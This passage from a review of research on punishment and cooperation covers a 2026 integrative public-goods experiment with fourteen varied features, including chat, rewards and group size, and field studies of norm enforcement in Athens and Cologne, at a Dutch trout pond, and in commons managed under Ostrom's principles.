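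The second comparison avoids much of this problem because each experiment had its own control group. It included 214 results on punishment from 91 studies, with an average effect of 0.60, or about 4 tokens on the earlier scale. Punishment again worked better in repeated games. Tests for missing studies found no clear sign of bias, although one came very close to the usual threshold. But Jin and colleagues expect 95 percent of true effects to fall between −0.64 and 1.84, so more data had not made the effect of punishment in a new setting much easier to predict.

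Together, the features they considered, from group size to participants' age, explained only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation rates. The rest may come from chance, unrecorded features, or features that matter only in combination. To study combinations, researchers need experiments in which many features vary independently.

### Fourteen features at once

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative experiments identify how punishment affects welfare in public goods games*, published such an experiment in *Science* in April. They recruited 7,100 people online, most of them through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. Each player received 20 coins per round, and the researchers varied these features:

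| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Punishment | Available or not |
| Group size | 2 to 20 |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 30 |
| MPCR | 0.06 to 0.7 |
| Contributions | Any amount, or all or nothing |
| Where the endowment starts | Player's own account (opt in) or common fund (opt out) |
| Chat | Available or not |
| Others' earnings and sanctions received | Visible or hidden |
| Identity of punishers and rewarders | Revealed or hidden |
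| Length of the game | Known or unknown to players |
| Cost of one unit of punishment or reward | 1 to 4 coins |
| Coins removed per coin spent on punishment | 1 to 4 |
| Rewards | Available or not |
| Coins given per coin spent on rewards | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The games came in pairs, and the two games in each pair differed only in whether players could punish. Any systematic difference in outcomes within the pairs must therefore come from punishment. Every game used the same software and procedure, so differences between the pairs cannot come from different laboratories.

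Alsobay and colleagues collected the data in two waves. In the first, they chose 320 combinations of features, spread evenly over all the possibilities, and generally ran each only once. A single game is weak evidence about its own setting, but comparing all the games can show which features go with better results. They used the data from these games to build statistical models that predict what groups earn when they can punish.

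For the second wave, the researchers drew 20 new pairs of games at random, preregistered them, and ran each version 8 to 12 times. None of these 40 combinations had been used to fit the models, so a model that had only fit chance patterns in the first wave would have predicted them badly.

### Higher contributions, lower earnings

In the first wave, people contributed 73 percent of their endowment without punishment and 80 percent with it. In the second, the figures were 74 and 82 percent. These increases are smaller than in most earlier laboratory experiments, but both are statistically clear.

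Comparing earnings takes more care, because the same behavior earns different amounts in different games. Suppose four players have 20 coins each. If nobody contributes, they keep 80 in total. If everyone contributes everything, they have 160 when the experimenter doubles the pot and 320 when the experimenter quadruples it. Researchers usually divide a group's earnings by the maximum possible, so a group that contributes nothing scores 0.5 in the first game and 0.25 in the second.

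The normalized efficiency scale described earlier removes this difference:

normalized efficiency = (net earnings − earnings if nobody contributes) ÷ (earnings if everyone contributes everything − earnings if nobody contributes)

A group that takes home 120 coins in the first game and a group that takes home 200 in the second both score 0.5, because each is halfway between its minimum and maximum. A group can score below 0 if its members contribute little and punish one another, and above 1 if rewards add enough money. Alsobay and colleagues excluded one game whose players had set up a system of mutual rewards.

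The table shows the averages in each wave and the settings in which punishment helped most and hurt most. For the first wave, the researchers grouped games with similar features into 20 clusters, because an estimate from a single pair of games is too unreliable.

| | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wave, average | 0.71 | 0.63 | −11% |
| First wave, best cluster | 0.56 | 0.80 | +43% |
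| First wave, worst cluster | 0.78 | 0.44 | −44% |
| Second wave, average | 0.72 | 0.68 | −5.5% |
| Second wave, best setting | 0.63 | 0.81 | +29% |
| Second wave, worst setting | 0.72 | 0.40 | −44% |

In the standard four-player game, full cooperation adds 12 tokens to each member's earnings, so the average loss in the first wave equals about one token per member per round. The average loss in the second wave was half as large and not quite statistically significant. Across the settings in that wave, results ranged from a gain of about 2 tokens to a loss of about 4.

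These figures also allow a rough estimate of the cost of punishment. In a group that uses no sanctions, normalized efficiency equals the share of the endowment that members contribute. The increase in contributions from 73 to 80 percent should therefore have raised efficiency by 0.07, but efficiency fell by 0.08. The cost of punishment was thus about 0.15, about twice the gain from the additional contributions.

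The highest and lowest of the 20 estimates probably exaggerate how much the true effect varies. Extremes among uncertain estimates are usually partly due to luck, and the researchers calculate that real differences between settings account for only a little over a third of the variation. The 43 percent gain deserves the most caution because it comes from a cluster of similar games rather than a single setting played many times. Still, tests that combine both waves indicate that chance alone is unlikely to have produced the variation, and the second wave again contained both large gains and large losses.

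### Communication and the other predictors

The most accurate model was an elastic net, a form of regression that gives little or no weight to features that barely improve its predictions. It included each feature by itself and in combination with every other one. To find out how much the model relied on a feature, Alsobay and colleagues shuffled that feature's values among the games of the second wave and measured how much worse the predictions became.

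| Feature shuffled | Increase in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Chat | 60% |
| Opting in or out | 18% |
| Number of rounds | 11.5% |
| Rewards | 4.6% |
| Cost and impact of punishment | Close to zero |

Whether players could contribute any amount and whether they could see one another's earnings were also among the most important features.

Groups with punishment consistently did better when members could chat, whatever the other features were. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets members agree on what everyone should give and what deserves punishment, which makes punishment less arbitrary and less likely to provoke retaliation. Members can also coordinate so that they don't all punish one free rider and miss another. The shared-resource experiments of 1992 fit this account, because fines did not benefit groups whose members could not talk.

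However, talking also raises cooperation by itself. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2009) pooled 45 results and found an average effect of 1.01, larger than the 0.70 for punishment. The effect depended on the type of communication. In 2006, Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman tested several types, with and without punishment. Typed chat worked almost as well as talking face to face, but exchanging only numbers through the computer did not raise contributions. The players in the 2026 experiment could write freely, so its findings may not apply to groups that can only announce what they plan to give.

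Bochet, Page and Putterman also show that punishment raises contributions even without communication. Balliet and colleagues record an effect of 0.96 for punishment in that experiment, well above the average. Communication seems to matter more for whether the higher contributions are worth the cost of punishment. A group that has agreed on full contributions needs to punish only the few who break the agreement.

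The 60 percent figure may somewhat overstate how much communication helps punishment in particular. The model predicts what groups with punishment earn, not the difference that punishment makes. It uses the earnings of the matching group without punishment, but in the first wave this was usually a single group, whose earnings depended partly on luck. So knowing whether players could talk would improve the prediction even if talking helped groups with and without punishment equally.

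Longer games improved the results of punishment only when players could chat, and less so when they could see one another's earnings. This finding is an average over many settings, including large groups and games in which everyone knew who the punishers were. It does not overturn the result of Gächter, Renner and Sefton, whose groups gained from punishment over 50 rounds without talking. Those groups had three members, who could contribute any amount and never learned who had punished whom. The newer finding is still a reason not to assume that longer games alone will make punishment beneficial.

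Seeing others' earnings might do harm by making members less willing to punish, either because they see that those who leave punishment to others earn more or because they fear retaliation. Alsobay and colleagues did not test either explanation.

The effect of punishment also depended on whether the coins started with the players, who could opt in, or in the fund, from which they could opt out. The two are financially the same, since a player who withdraws 5 of 20 coins from the fund has in effect contributed 15. Punishment worked better under opting out when players could choose any amount, but worse when they had to leave everything in or take everything out. Visible earnings reduced the benefit in the first case and increased the harm in the second. No existing theory predicts this pattern, and Alsobay and colleagues describe such three-way combinations as hard to interpret and often counterintuitive.

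Groups with punishment did better when members could also reward one another, whatever the other features were. This agrees with Sefton and colleagues' finding that groups with both options contributed the most and spent little on punishment. A higher MPCR also helped consistently, but its effect was too small to improve the predictions much.

The negligible role of cost and impact is harder to reconcile with earlier work, since a higher ratio of impact to cost clearly raised contributions and earnings in Nikiforakis and Normann's fixed groups. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have captured chance patterns in the first wave instead of the true effect of the ratio. Alternatively, the ratio may matter when everything else stays the same but have little effect compared with features such as chat. Someone designing rules for a particular group should therefore not treat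 the ratio as irrelevant.

### The model against human forecasters

Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 social scientists and 500 laypeople to predict the same 20 results that the model predicted. Like the model, the forecasters received the rules of each game and the groups' earnings without punishment. They estimated what groups would earn with punishment, as a share of the maximum.

The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the first wave's average every time. The model scored 0.53. The experts' average prediction scored 0.02 and the laypeople's scored 0.05. None of the 553 forecasters did better than the model.

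People evidently find it very hard to work out how a dozen features combine, and knowing the research did not help. But only six of the 53 experts were contacted directly because they had published studies on public-goods games. The others came from a general pool of social scientists and received no payment, while the laypeople could earn up to $10 for accuracy. The model's lead over the experts' average is also uncertain because there were only 20 results to predict, and the 95 percent confidence interval for that lead just includes zero.

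Groups earn more in some games than in others whether or not anyone punishes, and the model's score of 53 percent partly reflects its ability to predict those differences. The score is therefore not the share of variation in the effect of punishment that the model explained. It does show that the patterns in the first wave were regular enough to carry over to games that nobody had played before.

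### Online players and generous groups

People in these games contributed almost three quarters of their endowment without the threat of punishment, so punishment had little room to raise contributions. In the standard game, a group that gives 73 percent can gain at most 3.2 tokens per member per round. Nikiforakis and Normann's groups, which gave 4.7 of their 20 tokens without punishment, could gain about 9 tokens. The average loss in the 2026 experiment is therefore a poor guide to how punishment affects groups in which cooperation has already collapsed.

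It is also an average over the settings the researchers happened to include. Half the possible games let players chat, and many had large groups or a very low return on contributions. Different features, or different ranges for the same features, would have produced a different average. The differences between settings are more informative, because they depend less on how often each setting appeared.

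All the participants came from online platforms, and Alsobay and colleagues did not compare populations. Their experiment therefore cannot show why students in Boston gained from punishment while those in Muscat lost heavily under the same rules, or whether chat would have helped in Muscat, where people often punished contributors. The researchers expect both their model and the experts to predict less accurately across different populations.

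Almaatouq, one of the four researchers, warns against turning the results into policy. In MIT Sloan's *Integrative experiment design reveals hidden patterns in decades-old social science research* (2026), he says there is a large gap between these games and real problems such as vaccination or recycling. He advises policymakers to run an experiment of this kind in their own setting if they want to know how a measure would work there.

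## Evidence from outside the laboratory

In a standard punishment game, players can object to a free rider only by paying to punish them, and they never have to face the person they punished. Outside the laboratory, people can also complain, gossip, refuse favors or walk away, and the person punished can retaliate by doing more than taking a few tokens. In *Reciprocity*, Guala (2012) argues that these experiments therefore reveal less about everyday cooperation than many researchers assume.

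### Two readings of the experiments

Guala accepts a narrow reading of the experiments, in which they measure a psychological tendency, the willingness of many people to give up money to hurt a free rider. On a wide reading, the experiments also reproduce the mechanism that sustains cooperation in real communities. Guala argues that this wide reading needs support from the field, and that the field evidence is against it.

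He mainly criticizes strong reciprocity, the theory that people punish even when they will never gain from it. He contrasts it with weak reciprocity, in which people respond to a free rider by withdrawing their own cooperation. Withdrawal protects the person who does it and requires little sacrifice, but it works only if the group is small, its members expect to keep dealing with one another, and they can reliably find out who cheated. Supporters of strong reciprocity argue that large societies rarely meet these conditions, so costly punishment is also needed to sustain cooperation.

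Guala searched anthropologists' accounts of small societies without chiefs or courts for individuals who punish offenders at a material loss to themselves. He found no evidence of this, apart from conflicts over sex. People instead criticize, ridicule or avoid an offender, and they usually agree beforehand on anything harsher, so nobody bears the risk alone. Among Tsimane horticulturalists in Bolivia, most conflicts are between close relatives or regular partners, who generally prefer reconciliation to revenge. People with few long-term interests in common are more likely to withdraw or move away than to punish.

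According to the historians Guala cites, larger communities typically rely on institutions that coordinate punishment and make it less burdensome to carry out. Laboratory groups also respond to sanctions that take no money, as Masclet and colleagues showed with disapproval points. Guala's critique is therefore compatible with many of the experiments. It applies to the claim that individuals acting alone, at their own expense, keep real groups cooperating.

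### The replies

The journal printed replies with Guala's article. In one, *The punishment that sustains cooperation is often coordinated and costly*, Bowles, Boyd and colleagues (2012) agree that experiments are not models of cooperation but say they demonstrate the motives behind it. This is close to Guala's narrow reading. But Bowles and colleagues add that behavior in experiments predicts cooperation in the field, and that small societies without formal authorities depend on disciplining free riders, often at a cost to the punisher.

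A 2011 study by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd examined the Turkana, East African herders with no central government. Turkana raiding parties can include several hundred men, most of whom are not relatives or everyday companions. Communities beat or fine men who desert or act as cowards. These penalties are much harsher than gossip, but the community imposes them together, so they are poor evidence that individuals punish without coordination. Researchers who disagree about what should count as costly punishment can therefore both cite the Turkana in support of their views.

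Gächter replied that punishment is rarely used in the laboratory too when it succeeds, as in his own 50-round game. An anthropologist watching such a group would see little punishment and might wrongly conclude that it did not matter. However, a society in which nobody would punish could look the same. To tell the two apart, someone has to break a rule and see whether anyone punishes it.

### Breaking a norm on purpose

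In *Norm enforcement in the city*, Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012) staged 300 norm violations in the main subway station in Athens. About 650,000 passengers use its two lines every day, so witnesses had little reason to expect to meet the offender again. In half of the trials, an actor stood on the left side of an escalator and blocked the person behind. The actor ignored the first request to move, so the passenger had to insist. In the other half, an actor dropped a ball of paper or a plastic bottle in a corridor while one passenger walked behind.

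The researchers also described one of these violations to each of 150 other passengers and asked how they would react.

| | Escalator | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses who enforced the norm | 29 of 150 (19%) | 6 of 150 (4%) |
| Survey respondents who said they would be bothered | 34 of 75 | 68 of 75 |
| Survey respondents who said they would step in | 29% | 19% |
| Share giving fear of retaliation as a reason, among those bothered but unwilling to step in | 45% | 72% |

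Overall, 11.7 percent of witnesses enforced the norm. They enforced it much less often against littering than against blocking an escalator, although littering bothered people more. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that everyone knows not to litter, so someone who litters anyway seems likely to respond badly to criticism, whereas someone blocking an escalator may not know the custom. A blocked passenger also has a personal grievance, and Pedersen and colleagues found that victims punish more than bystanders. Only 5 of the 23 escalator enforcers interviewed said they acted only because they were in a hurry, but others may still have been annoyed at being blocked.

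In the 16-city experiment, 89 percent of the Athens students punished someone at least once, about eight times the rate among passengers. That comparison exaggerates the difference between laboratory and field, because the students had ten rounds and three possible targets, while each passenger had a single chance. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, 24 to 35 percent of players punished in an average round, so laboratory players may punish only two or three times as often as passengers. The risk of retaliation probably explains part of the remaining difference. When Nikiforakis let targets retaliate in the laboratory, the share of participants who ever punished fell from 90 to 69 percent.

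Researchers later staged littering in Bern, Zurich and New York City. They also found less enforcement than in standard laboratory experiments, and more of it in Switzerland than in New York.

### Withholding help

The passengers in Athens could only confront the offender or do nothing. In a 2014 experiment at the two busiest train stations in Cologne, Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Bettina Rockenbach gave witnesses a less confrontational option. An actor threw a coffee cup onto the platform and, in some trials, then dropped some books. Witnesses could punish the litterer by not helping to pick up the books.

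*How do we punish norm violators?* (2014), a summary from the University of Cologne, reports how witnesses responded to littering. When witnesses could only confront the litterer, 17 percent did so. When they could also withhold help, 6.8 percent confronted the litterer. Witnesses helped 18.6 percent of the time when the person had littered, compared with 39.7 percent when the person had not. Littering therefore roughly halved a person's chance of being helped. This supports Guala's view that people choose a sanction that is easy to impose when they have one.

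The experiment also tested whether punishers gain a good reputation among strangers. According to NYU Abu Dhabi's *The Unexpected Outcomes of Direct and Indirect Punishment*, an actor who dropped some books after scolding a litterer was no more likely to receive help than one who had done nothing. The hope of a reward from bystanders therefore probably does not explain why people confront others.

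Witnesses in Cologne confronted female offenders nearly five times as often as male offenders, perhaps because they thought women less likely to retaliate. But the Cologne finding may not apply elsewhere, since the offender's sex made no difference in Athens, where witnesses confronted 13 of 100 women and 12 of 100 men of the same height.

### Worse offenses, the same response

Players in laboratory games punish larger shortfalls more heavily. Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach (2016), in *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, tested whether strangers also respond more strongly to worse offenses. At the Cologne stations, actresses threw down either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of trash that included the same cup. Each condition had about 100 witnesses. The last row of the table comes from a separate survey.

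| | Coffee cup | Bag of trash |
|---|---|---|
| Confronted her, when she dropped no books | 19% | 21% |
| Confronted her, when she also dropped books | 11% | 8% |
| Helped her pick up the books | 13% | 12% |
| Share giving fear of retaliation as a reason, among those bothered but unwilling to confront her | 54% | 67% |

Survey respondents judged dropping the bag to be the worse offense and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. Yet witnesses were no more likely to confront the actress over it or to withhold help from her, and those who confronted her were not significantly harsher. These responses would thus give someone who has decided to litter little reason to litter less.

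The researchers calculated that about 58 percent of witnesses would have confronted the actress with the bag if severity had mattered as much as it did for Fehr and Gächter's players. That benchmark is probably too high, because it is based on how much more money players spent on punishing large shortfalls, and the number of players who punished may not have risen in proportion. Both offenses were minor, and the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but it is still good evidence against a large effect of severity.

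Fear can explain why people did not confront the worse offender more often, since they expected more retaliation from that person, but it does not explain why they withheld help equally often from both. Most survey respondents who would refuse to help one of the litterers would refuse to help both, which suggests that dropping even a coffee cup was enough to lose their goodwill.

Other studies also found that people weigh several things before they react. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, the form of punishment depended on the benefit of changing the offender's behavior, the risk of retaliation and the punisher's emotions. Some people may also consider it improper to intervene. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, a preregistered study from January 2026, showed participants how others responded to everyday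 violations. Participants tended to adopt the kind of punishment they had seen, even for different violations. Local habits could therefore explain some of the difference between Switzerland and New York.

Unlike players in laboratory games, witnesses to staged violations do not know they are being studied, and they face the real risks of confronting a stranger. But the offenders are actors following a script, so these experiments cannot show whether punishment improves anyone's behavior or does more good than harm. The researchers also arranged for one witness to be clearly responsible for reacting. Confrontation may be even rarer in a crowd, where each person can leave it to someone else.

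### Punishment and reward at a trout pond

Noussair, van Soest and Stoop (2011), in *Punishment, reward, and cooperation in a framed field experiment*, measured cooperation as well as punishment. They recruited 112 regular customers of a Dutch fishing pond and put them in anonymous groups of four. For the first 90 minutes, each person could catch up to two trout per half hour. In a second period, people could catch as many fish as they liked and received €2 for each. Everyone was initially allotted 150 minutes for this second period, but each fish a person caught in the first period took ten minutes from the allotment of each of the other three group members.

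Catching a fish early therefore took a total of 30 minutes from the rest of the group but nothing from the person who caught it. In a survey of 21 customers, 19 said they would rather wait 90 minutes and then have the full 150 minutes than fish for the first 90 minutes and stop.

Twelve groups played without sanctions. In eight others, members could give up five minutes of their own later fishing time to take 15 minutes from someone else. In another eight, they could give up five minutes to add 15 to someone else's time. Neither option changed how many fish people caught or how often they cast their lines.

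The total number of five-minute blocks that people spent shows roughly how punishment and rewards affected the groups' fishing time:

| Per person | Punishment groups | Reward groups |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on sanctions | 5 | 14 |
| Minutes lost or gained from others' sanctions | −15 | +43 |
| Net effect | −21 | +29 |

Neither punishment nor rewards improved cooperation. Punishment left people with less time, while rewards left them with more because every minute spent on a reward created three.

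People who had caught nothing did most of the punishing, mainly of those who had caught something. Noussair and colleagues call the punishers cooperators, which would match the usual laboratory pattern, but this is doubtful. People in the punishment groups ended about three quarters of their half-hour periods without a fish, and the researchers found no sign that anyone was deliberately limiting their catch. Many of the punishers had probably been unlucky and may have envied those who had been luckier.

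Punishment also had little room to increase cooperation, because members of these groups caught an average of only about one fish each in the first 90 minutes, so a typical person lost about 31 of the 150 minutes. With just eight groups per sanction, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But people who received punishment caught more fish in the next period, the opposite of the response seen in the laboratory.

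Noussair and colleagues suggest that customers at a fishing pond admire skill and expect everyone to catch as much as possible. Someone punished with lost fishing time for catching a trout may therefore see this as unfair. Catch also depends only loosely on effort, and Ambrus and Greiner found that punishment is less effective when people cannot see exactly what others have done.

The participants themselves do not seem to explain the lack of cooperation at the pond. In an ordinary laboratory game, customers from the same pond contributed part of their money and then gave less over time, much as students do. Stoop, Noussair and van Soest, in *From the lab to the field*, ruled out both the participants and the laboratory setting as causes and attributed the lack of cooperation to the activity. A 2010 laboratory experiment by Marco Janssen and colleagues supports this explanation, since its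 game was more like fishing and its results agree with those from the pond, unlike those of the standard game. Its players harvested a shared resource in real time on a screen, and punishment did not reduce overuse unless they could also talk.

### Commons that last

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared pastures, forests and irrigation systems that communities had managed for generations with others that had failed. She identified features that the lasting ones tended to share. The people who watched for violations were users themselves or answered to the users. Offenders faced graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with the seriousness of the offense and with repetition.

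These communities often made enforcement easy or even profitable. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined people for sending too many cows to the summer pasture kept half the money. Where farmers take turns using irrigation water, the next in line has a reason to make sure that the current user stops on time. Such arrangements reduce the second-order free-rider problem, because monitors benefit from doing their job.

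A small first penalty lets an offender know that others have noticed, without ruining someone who made a mistake or had an emergency. It may also provoke less retaliation than a heavy one, as in Rockenbach and Wolff's groups, where restrained punishers did best. Communities know who has offended before, so they can increase the penalty for repeat offenders, and no individual has to confront the offender alone. The strangers in Cologne did not increase the penalty even for a worse offense.

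Ostrom also replied to Guala, pointing out that her earlier research had never presented punishment alone as the solution, and that groups did better when they agreed on their own rules and used graduated sanctions. Her laboratory study with Walker and Gardner fits this view, since the groups that adopted their own fines earned the most. The Ugandan experiment fits it too, since elected monitors raised contributions more than randomly chosen ones.

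Case comparisons cover centuries and real livelihoods, which laboratory experiments cannot do. But they cannot establish how much graduated sanctions contribute to a community's survival, because nobody assigned the sanctions at random and lasting communities tend to have several helpful features at once. For example, a community with trusting members and a productive pasture might find it easier both to survive and to keep its penalties mild.

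### Conditional cooperators and forests

Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) studied 49 groups that managed forests in Ethiopia. They used an economic game to find out what share of each group's members were conditional cooperators, asked members how much time they spent monitoring the forest, and measured the forest's condition.

Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time on monitoring. This supports Bowles and colleagues' claim that behavior in experiments predicts cooperation in the field. It also shows people giving up time from their own work to enforce rules. However, patrolling is a regular duty that members can share, which is quite different from an angry individual paying to punish a free rider.

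The study cannot show that conditional cooperators caused the forests to do better. People might instead have learned from years of successful management to expect cooperation and return it. Monitoring may also be easier to organize where the forest is already worth protecting.

Tara Slough and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by assigning monitoring at random. In trials in six countries, they introduced it in 400 communities that shared forests, water or other resources, and compared them with 347 others. Most of the 400 took up regular monitoring, and on average the monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource. The effect was smaller than Ostrom's cases might suggest, but outsiders had introduced the monitoring and the trials lasted only about a year.
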